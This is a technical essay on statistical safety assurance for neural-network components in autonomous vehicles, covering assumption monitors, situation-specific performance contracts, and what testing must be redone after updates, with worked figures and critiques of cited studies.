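A car in use can measure its speed continuously and its deceleration at every ordinary stop, but not its distance error, because outside the test track it has no true distance to compare with. Zheng and colleagues note more generally that some verified properties depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, or take too long to evaluate while the system is running.

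A monitor can only estimate the probability that such assumptions hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built monitors for the three kinds of assumption behind a reachability proof: where the system starts, how it moves and how its measurements relate to the true state. They adjusted each monitor's output to match observed frequencies, then combined the outputs, for instance by multiplying them.

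The tests used Mountain Car and a simulated underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. In some Mountain Car runs the hill was steeper than the proof allowed, and the underwater vehicle had a 33% chance of a stuck fin. One monitor estimated whether the state (for Mountain Car, the starting position and sensor noise) was within the range covered by the proof. The other checked whether recent measurements were consistent with the assumed dynamics. The table shows how often a monitor gave a randomly chosen safe moment a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where guessing would score 50%.

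| Monitor | Mountain Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State or starting conditions | 70% | 80% |
| Dynamics | 67% | 66% |
| Product of both | 78% | 82% |

Combining the monitors helped, but only slightly for the underwater vehicle, and those results come from just 194 runs. The product also sometimes overstated the chance of safety, by about 18 percentage points in the worst of ten confidence ranges for both systems.

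The theory gives only a weak guarantee. If each monitor's stated probability is wrong by at most 5 percentage points and the product is 90%, both assumptions hold with probability at least 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. This requires the two assumptions to be independent once the product is known, but without that requirement the figure falls only to 70%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than for final judgments of safety, which seems right for systems that must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes.

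A monitor is most useful when a broken assumption usually leads to failure. It did in these experiments, where the system stayed safe in only 18% of Mountain Car cases and 6% of underwater cases with a broken assumption. But for the braking car, seven of the eight large overestimates were harmless, so even a monitor that detected them perfectly would give seven false alarms for every collision.

### From system safety to component requirements

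The braking proof turns a requirement for the car into a requirement that the network overestimate by no more than 2 m. Pai similarly derives a probabilistic requirement for the network in a system that warns pilots about no-entry signs. A faulty warning counts as a minor failure because pilots also watch for the signs, and aviation guidance permits one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis allowed missed signs to cause 4 failures per 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two signs, so the network's target is 2 failures per 10,000 signs.

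The figure of 12 images per sign depends on how the aircraft moves. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 m during the pilot's assumed reaction time of 3 seconds and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². The system must detect signs from 85 m away, which leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds, to take the images. Pai limits misses to 10% of single images, which leaves some margin. If misses were independent, a rate of 12.4% would just meet the target, and at 10% the system would miss about 0.5 signs in 10,000.

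This derivation makes it easy to work out the effect of a change. At 35 knots, for example, reaction and braking would take up 81 of the 85 m, leaving time for about two images at the same frame rate, when a warning requires six detections. Pai also lists conditions outside the network, such as a working camera and no other signs that resemble a no-entry sign.

### Contracts for particular situations

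One requirement for all conditions can hide the fog problem even when the data include fog. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a framework that gives a component a separate contract for each situation, such as rain at night. They tested it on YOLOv12, an object detector, using the BDD100K collection of driving images. These are the results for detecting people:

| Conditions | People in the images | Detected |
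|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 22.7% |

The foggy images contain 22 people, and missing all of them would have lowered the overall detection rate by only 0.02 percentage points. CUBICS reports an expected rate of 25% for these images, after adding one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss to each count. It also reports an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations. This is 8.3% for the foggy images and less than 0.01% for all images together. When CUBICS combines the separate contracts into an overall figure, the expected rate stays at 65.3%, but the uncertainty is 21 times as large as for the pooled data. For the other object types reported, it was 15 to 25 times as large.

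Herd and colleagues place the foggy images among situations where performance looks adequate but needs more testing, but the data suggest that performance is worse than that. The system detected 5 of 22 people, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 8% to 45%, well below the rate in clear daylight. The interval assumes independent detections, which may not hold because several of the 22 people may appear in the same image. Even so, a company would have good reason to restrict driving in fog until it has more data.

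The contracts also depend on correct weather labels. If 22 people from the clear daytime images, about 0.5% of that group, were mislabeled as "foggy, dawn or dusk", the measured detection rate for fog would rise from 23% to about 44%. Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty increases as more data end up in the wrong group. But by their formula, it would fall here from 8.3% to 4.3%, because the formula depends only on the number of observations.

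The number of contracts grows quickly, since twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million situations, most of them with no data. So far Herd and colleagues have applied CUBICS only to single components, without deriving a bound for a whole vehicle. CUBICS treats a missed person far away the same as one directly ahead, and weights old and new data equally even if the network's performance has drifted. A situation that nobody listed has no contract, and the overall figure doesn't account for it.

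## What must be redone when a model is updated

Changing the controller or the vehicle can mean retesting an unchanged network, because the network's recorded errors depend on them too. Some changes also leave old episodes from whole-system sampling usable. Vin and colleagues therefore overstate the advantage of composition when they argue that an engineer who uses it has to retest only the components that changed, whereas any change makes whole-system results obsolete. The table shows what each approach needs after five common changes.

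| Change | Safety proof | Error data | Whole-system episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Stands for any errors within the proved limits | New episodes | New episodes |
| New controller | Redo | Usually new episodes | Usually new episodes |
| New vehicle dynamics | Redo | Recount, if images and path are unaffected | Usually new episodes |
| New safety requirement | Redo, sometimes from stored reachable sets | Recount | Recount |
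| New environment | Stands, if the vehicle behaves as before | New episodes or reweighting | New episodes or reweighting |

### A retrained network

The braking proof still holds after retraining, so the engineer only has to show that the new network's overestimates stay within e* = 2 m.

The engineer normally needs new closed-loop episodes and can't just run the new network on images stored from the old ones, because the old network's estimates affected what the camera recorded. The old car began braking when its estimate reached 12 m. If its estimates were accurate, its images from 11 m away were taken from a car that had slowed to 9.5 m/s, with its nose dipping. A new network that reacts later would receive images taken from 11 m at full speed. In a system that steers, such as the small racing car, every estimate changes the path, so two networks soon receive different images.

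Suppose 1,000 new episodes contain three overestimates of more than 2 m and no collisions. At 95% confidence, these episodes give a compositional bound of 0.77% and a whole-system bound of 0.30%, so composition has no advantage in data after retraining. It does let the engineer reuse the existing proof, but whole-system sampling requires no proof.

Reusing the proof can still save a lot of computing. For Mountain Car with seven regions, the reachability analysis by Geng, Waite and colleagues took 256 hours. It used the old network's error bounds, so it covers a new network only if none of the seven bounds has grown. An engineer who expects to retrain often can make reuse more likely by proving safety for bounds somewhat wider than the current network needs, if the proof still succeeds. Each later version then only has to keep the number of episodes that exceed those bounds low enough.

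Composition does save data when the recordings don't depend on any network. For the braking car, a test driver could approach a soft target at a steady 10 m/s until the car is 10 m away, with the camera running. A network has no influence on the car until it brakes, so every version receives the same images up to that moment, and the engineer can replay the recordings through each new version without another drive. The recordings must not be part of the training data, and reusing them weakens the statistical guarantee.

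### A new controller

If the engineer raises the braking threshold from 12 m to 13 m, the new proof takes one line, since the car still needs 10 m to stop and the tolerance becomes 3 m. The old collision count also remains usable. Until the new controller brakes, the car follows the same path and receives the same estimates as before, so the new controller brakes no later than the old one. Any episode that ended without a collision would still end without one, so the bound of 0.47% still holds. If the engineer instead lowers the threshold to 11 m, this argument no longer applies, and both approaches need new episodes.

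With interval models, an engineer can reuse more of the data. Peper and colleagues placed the Mountain Car in each tile, so no controller influenced which states appear in the data. If the controller changes, the engineer could keep all the images and rebuild only the transitions, which would take about five minutes on the original study's laptop. This assumes that errors depend only on the current tile.

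A new controller can also change how the people around it behave. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but might not cross in front of one that accelerates. As in their later study of model errors, they collect new episodes after every update and add a margin for the next update.

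Suppose the car first allows for the pedestrian straying 2 m from the predicted path, and the recorded episodes then give a bound of 1 m. The engineer would like to reduce the allowance to 1 m, but this would change the car's driving and therefore the pedestrian's path. If each metre taken off the allowance can make the pedestrian stray up to half a metre further, the smallest safe allowance r satisfies

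r = 1 + 0.5 × (2 − r)

which gives 1.33 m. The factor of 0.5 has to come from known limits on how strongly people and vehicles react. In the later study, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate a similar factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so the method suits short episodes and small updates.

### New brakes or a new requirement

Worn brakes lower the error tolerance, but the engineer can recount the stored errors against the new limit. This works because the brakes don't affect what the camera sees before braking begins. A heavier load that tilts the camera would change the images, and less grip would change the racing car's path through the corner. In both cases, the stored errors would also be out of date.

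Whole-system sampling needs new episodes for the weaker brakes. For stronger brakes, the old collision count still gives a valid upper bound, because the car would stop at least as early as before.

Sampling requires less rework than the compositional approach when the safety requirement changes. Suppose a regulator decides that the car must stop at least 1 m from the obstacle. If the engineer stored the final distance in each of the 1,000 episodes, sampling requires no new runs. If six of those episodes ended closer than 1 m, the new bound would be 1.2%. The compositional claim needs a new proof, in which braking must begin by 11 m and the tolerance falls to 1 m. If 25 of the stored episodes contain an overestimate of more than 1 m, the new bound is 3.5%.

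The new proof can reuse the racing car's stored reachable sets because they don't depend on where the walls are. After moving a wall, the engineer only has to check whether it overlaps those sets.

Rescoring works only if the old record includes the quantity the requirement concerns and covers enough time to test it. A log of distances can't show whether the car braked too sharply for its passengers, and a five-second episode can't test a requirement about the first ten seconds. The engineer must also choose the requirement without using the data. If the engineer tries 20 requirements and reports the one the car happened to meet, the stated confidence no longer holds.

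### Carrying old episodes forward

#### Running both versions on the same scenes

In a simulator, the engineer can run the old and new versions on identical scenes, so both get the same mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose each version fails in 1% of scenes and both fail in 0.8%. Measuring the difference between their failure rates to a given precision then takes about a fifth as many runs as it would with separate scenes for each version.

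*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports savings of 38-fold and 3-fold in comparisons of programmes to prevent maternal deaths, but the two runs have to stay matched. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) points out that many simulators draw all their random numbers from one stream. If the new car brakes earlier and the simulator uses one extra number, every later event gets a different number in the two runs. The paper proposes tying each random number to a particular event.

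Pairing is less helpful for bounding how often the new version fails. Its failure probability is

p_new = p_old + b − c

where b is the share of scenes in which only the new version fails and c the share in which only the old one does. As with the comparison of simulator and road, showing that b is small takes as many scenes as bounding p_new directly.

When most runs would turn out exactly the same, the engineer can avoid repeating them by replaying the images from each old simulated episode through the new network. If both networks first read 12 m or less at the same image, the car brakes at the same moment and the outcome is unchanged. If this happens in 900 of 1,000 episodes, only 100 need a new run, and the bound still uses all 1,000. The simulator must recreate those 100 scenes exactly, which a test track cannot do, and the new network must not have trained on any of the 1,000 episodes.

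*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to classifiers. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% confidence takes more than 46,000 labelled examples. If two versions disagree on at most 10% of examples, the paper's method can estimate their difference in accuracy equally precisely with about 2,200 labels, because people need to label only the examples on which the versions disagree.

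#### Reweighting

When only the environment changes, the engineer can give more weight to old episodes that resemble the new conditions. Suppose the 1,000 episodes include 800 on dry roads with no collisions and 200 in rain with one collision, and the car will now operate in a city where half of all episodes are rainy. Dividing the permitted error equally between the two conditions gives upper bounds on the collision rate of 0.46% for dry roads and 2.75% for rain. The bound for the new city is their average, 1.6%. The same calculation works for the rate of large distance errors.

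This assumes that the failure rate within each condition stays the same. If rain is heavier in the new city, the old rainy episodes will poorly predict failures there. Herd and colleagues make a similar assumption for each situation in CUBICS. The engineer must also know the new proportion of each condition. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues warn that conformal methods with estimated weights can lose some of their guaranteed coverage.

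Reweighting old episodes helps little after retraining. A deterministic network gives one output for each image, so if the new network would have acted differently, the old episode could not occur under it and gets a weight of zero. Reweighting also cannot supply the episodes that only the new network would produce. For a controller that chooses its actions at random, an episode's weight is the product, over all steps, of each action's probability under the new controller divided by its probability under the old one. If each of 100 actions is 5% more likely under the new controller, the episode gets a weight of about 131, and a few such episodes can dominate the estimate.

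#### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate before the new tests, and updates it with the results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that, with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore states only a few beliefs they can defend and uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence.

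*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies software whose replacement is believed to be better. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies that paper's method to a vehicle that moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the failure probability is at most 0.01% per scenario, and 90% confident that it is no higher in summer than in winter. The second belief is based on adverse scenarios making up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

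After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence is 84.4% that the summer failure probability is at most 0.1%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to 89.9%. The winter scenarios replace an estimated 120 summer ones.

These confidence levels seem too high, because the following prior satisfies all of the assessor's stated beliefs and gives less:

| Prior probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
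|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0 | just above 0.1% |
| 10% | just above 0.1% | just above 0.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 0.01% |

With this prior, the winter data raise the confidence from 82.7% to 84.7%. Winter driving cannot rule out the second row, in which the car fails in summer but never in winter. With 200 summer scenarios, no amount of winter driving raises the confidence above 86%.

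Most of the saving comes from the assessor's prior beliefs. Even without winter data, the assessor would need only about 1,730 failure-free summer scenarios to reach 95% confidence, compared with 2,995 for someone with no prior beliefs.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) addresses changes to the vehicle. The claim that safety is "no worse" than before is harder to justify for a retrained network than for a change of season. Suppose an old network makes ten dangerous errors in 10,000 episodes, and a separate safety monitor catches nine, leaving one that causes a collision. The new network makes only four such errors in the same number of episodes, but the monitor catches just two because they are of a kind it often misses. Collisions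 double from one to two even though the network has improved.

### Testing version after version

The more versions a company tests, the more chances it has to pass a bad one. A version with a failure probability just above 1% passes the 299-episode test for the 1% limit almost 5% of the time. If ten such versions take the test, each with fresh episodes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

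The simplest correction is to divide δ = 0.05 equally among the ten versions. Each then has a permitted error of 0.5% and needs

ln 0.005 / ln 0.99 = 527.2

or 528 clean episodes. This makes 5,280 for all ten, compared with 2,990 if the company ignores the problem. The same correction applies to counts of large errors. The safety proof needs no correction, because its truth does not depend on a random sample.

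In a simulator, all ten versions can use the same 528 scenes, as long as the developers don't learn any results before the last version is ready. Otherwise they could adapt the next version to the test. Renggli and colleagues calculate the effect of telling developers only whether each version passed. Ten results can form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences, and each could lead to different versions, so the permitted error has to cover all of them.

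| Test for a 1% failure probability | Clean episodes |
|---|---|
| One version | 299 |
| Ten versions, results withheld | 528 |
| Ten versions, pass or fail revealed each time | 988 |
| Ten versions, with a new set of scenes after every pass | 528 per set |

In the last case, developers using the current set have seen only failures, so the results give them no choice about what to do next. None of these figures shows which scenes the car failed. If developers knew, they could train the network on those scenes.

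#### Choosing the winner

Suppose a company has ten networks, each of which exceeds the 2 m tolerance in exactly 1% of episodes. It tests each one on its own 1,000 episodes and keeps the one with the fewest large errors. A network's Clopper–Pearson bound falls below the true 1% if the network makes four or fewer large errors, which happens 2.9% of the time. The best of the ten makes four or fewer about 25% of the time, so the bound for the chosen network is wrong that often, even though the company computed it correctly.

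Conformal bounds have the same problem if the company picks the network with the smallest bound, since that bound may be small because of a lucky calibration set. The company can avoid this by choosing a network first and then testing it on new data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires this of AI agents that propose changes to themselves. The audit data must date from after the candidate update is frozen, and the candidate must be no worse than a stable reference on every protected capability.

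The fixed reference matters because small losses add up. If each update is allowed to be 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, ten updates can raise the failure probability by one percentage point and still pass every comparison.

### Checking an old model against new data

Engineers can also keep an old interval model and check whether it fits new data. Peper and colleagues do this separately for each tile of the state space. They start by treating every possible set of error frequencies as equally plausible, then update this belief with the errors counted in the new environment and draw many random sets of frequencies from it. The share of these sets that lies within the old intervals is the confidence that the old model still holds in that tile. The median confidence over all tiles is the score for the whole system.

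They tested the score on the simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint, with 1,000 runs in each environment. They created new environments by adding a constant offset to the position estimates.

| Offset | Environments | Runs that reached the waypoint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| 2.45 to 3.00 | 10 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0% |

The score separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy. In the mildest of the ten altered environments, about half of the runs failed, so ten complete runs would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets, where an engineer would most need the score, because they could not tell from the success rates whether the old model still applied.

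The median also gives less assurance than the paper's theorem, which carries the old safety guarantee over to the new environment if the entire new system lies within the old model. That requires every tile to fit. Peper and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee for their most conservative method, which uses the lowest score of any tile. They prefer the median in practice because tiles with little new data get very low scores. But the median can be 78% even if the network has become useless in 40% of the tiles, for example wherever the sun shines into the camera.

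Even the lowest score is too high for the theorem as a whole, because it measures the fit of only one tile. If each of the 576 tiles independently had a 78% chance of fitting, the chance that all of them fit would be practically zero.

All of these tests changed the environment but not how the agent estimates positions. The same calculation could compare a retrained network with the old model, but nobody has shown that it would detect the change. Retraining often improves a network in most situations but makes it worse in a few, which a median is poorly suited to finding.

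Wider intervals make an old model more likely to fit a new network, but they weaken the safety guarantee. In the waypoint task, building the model took only about two minutes. An engineer with enough new data in every tile could compute new intervals and rerun the model checker to get a guarantee for the new network.
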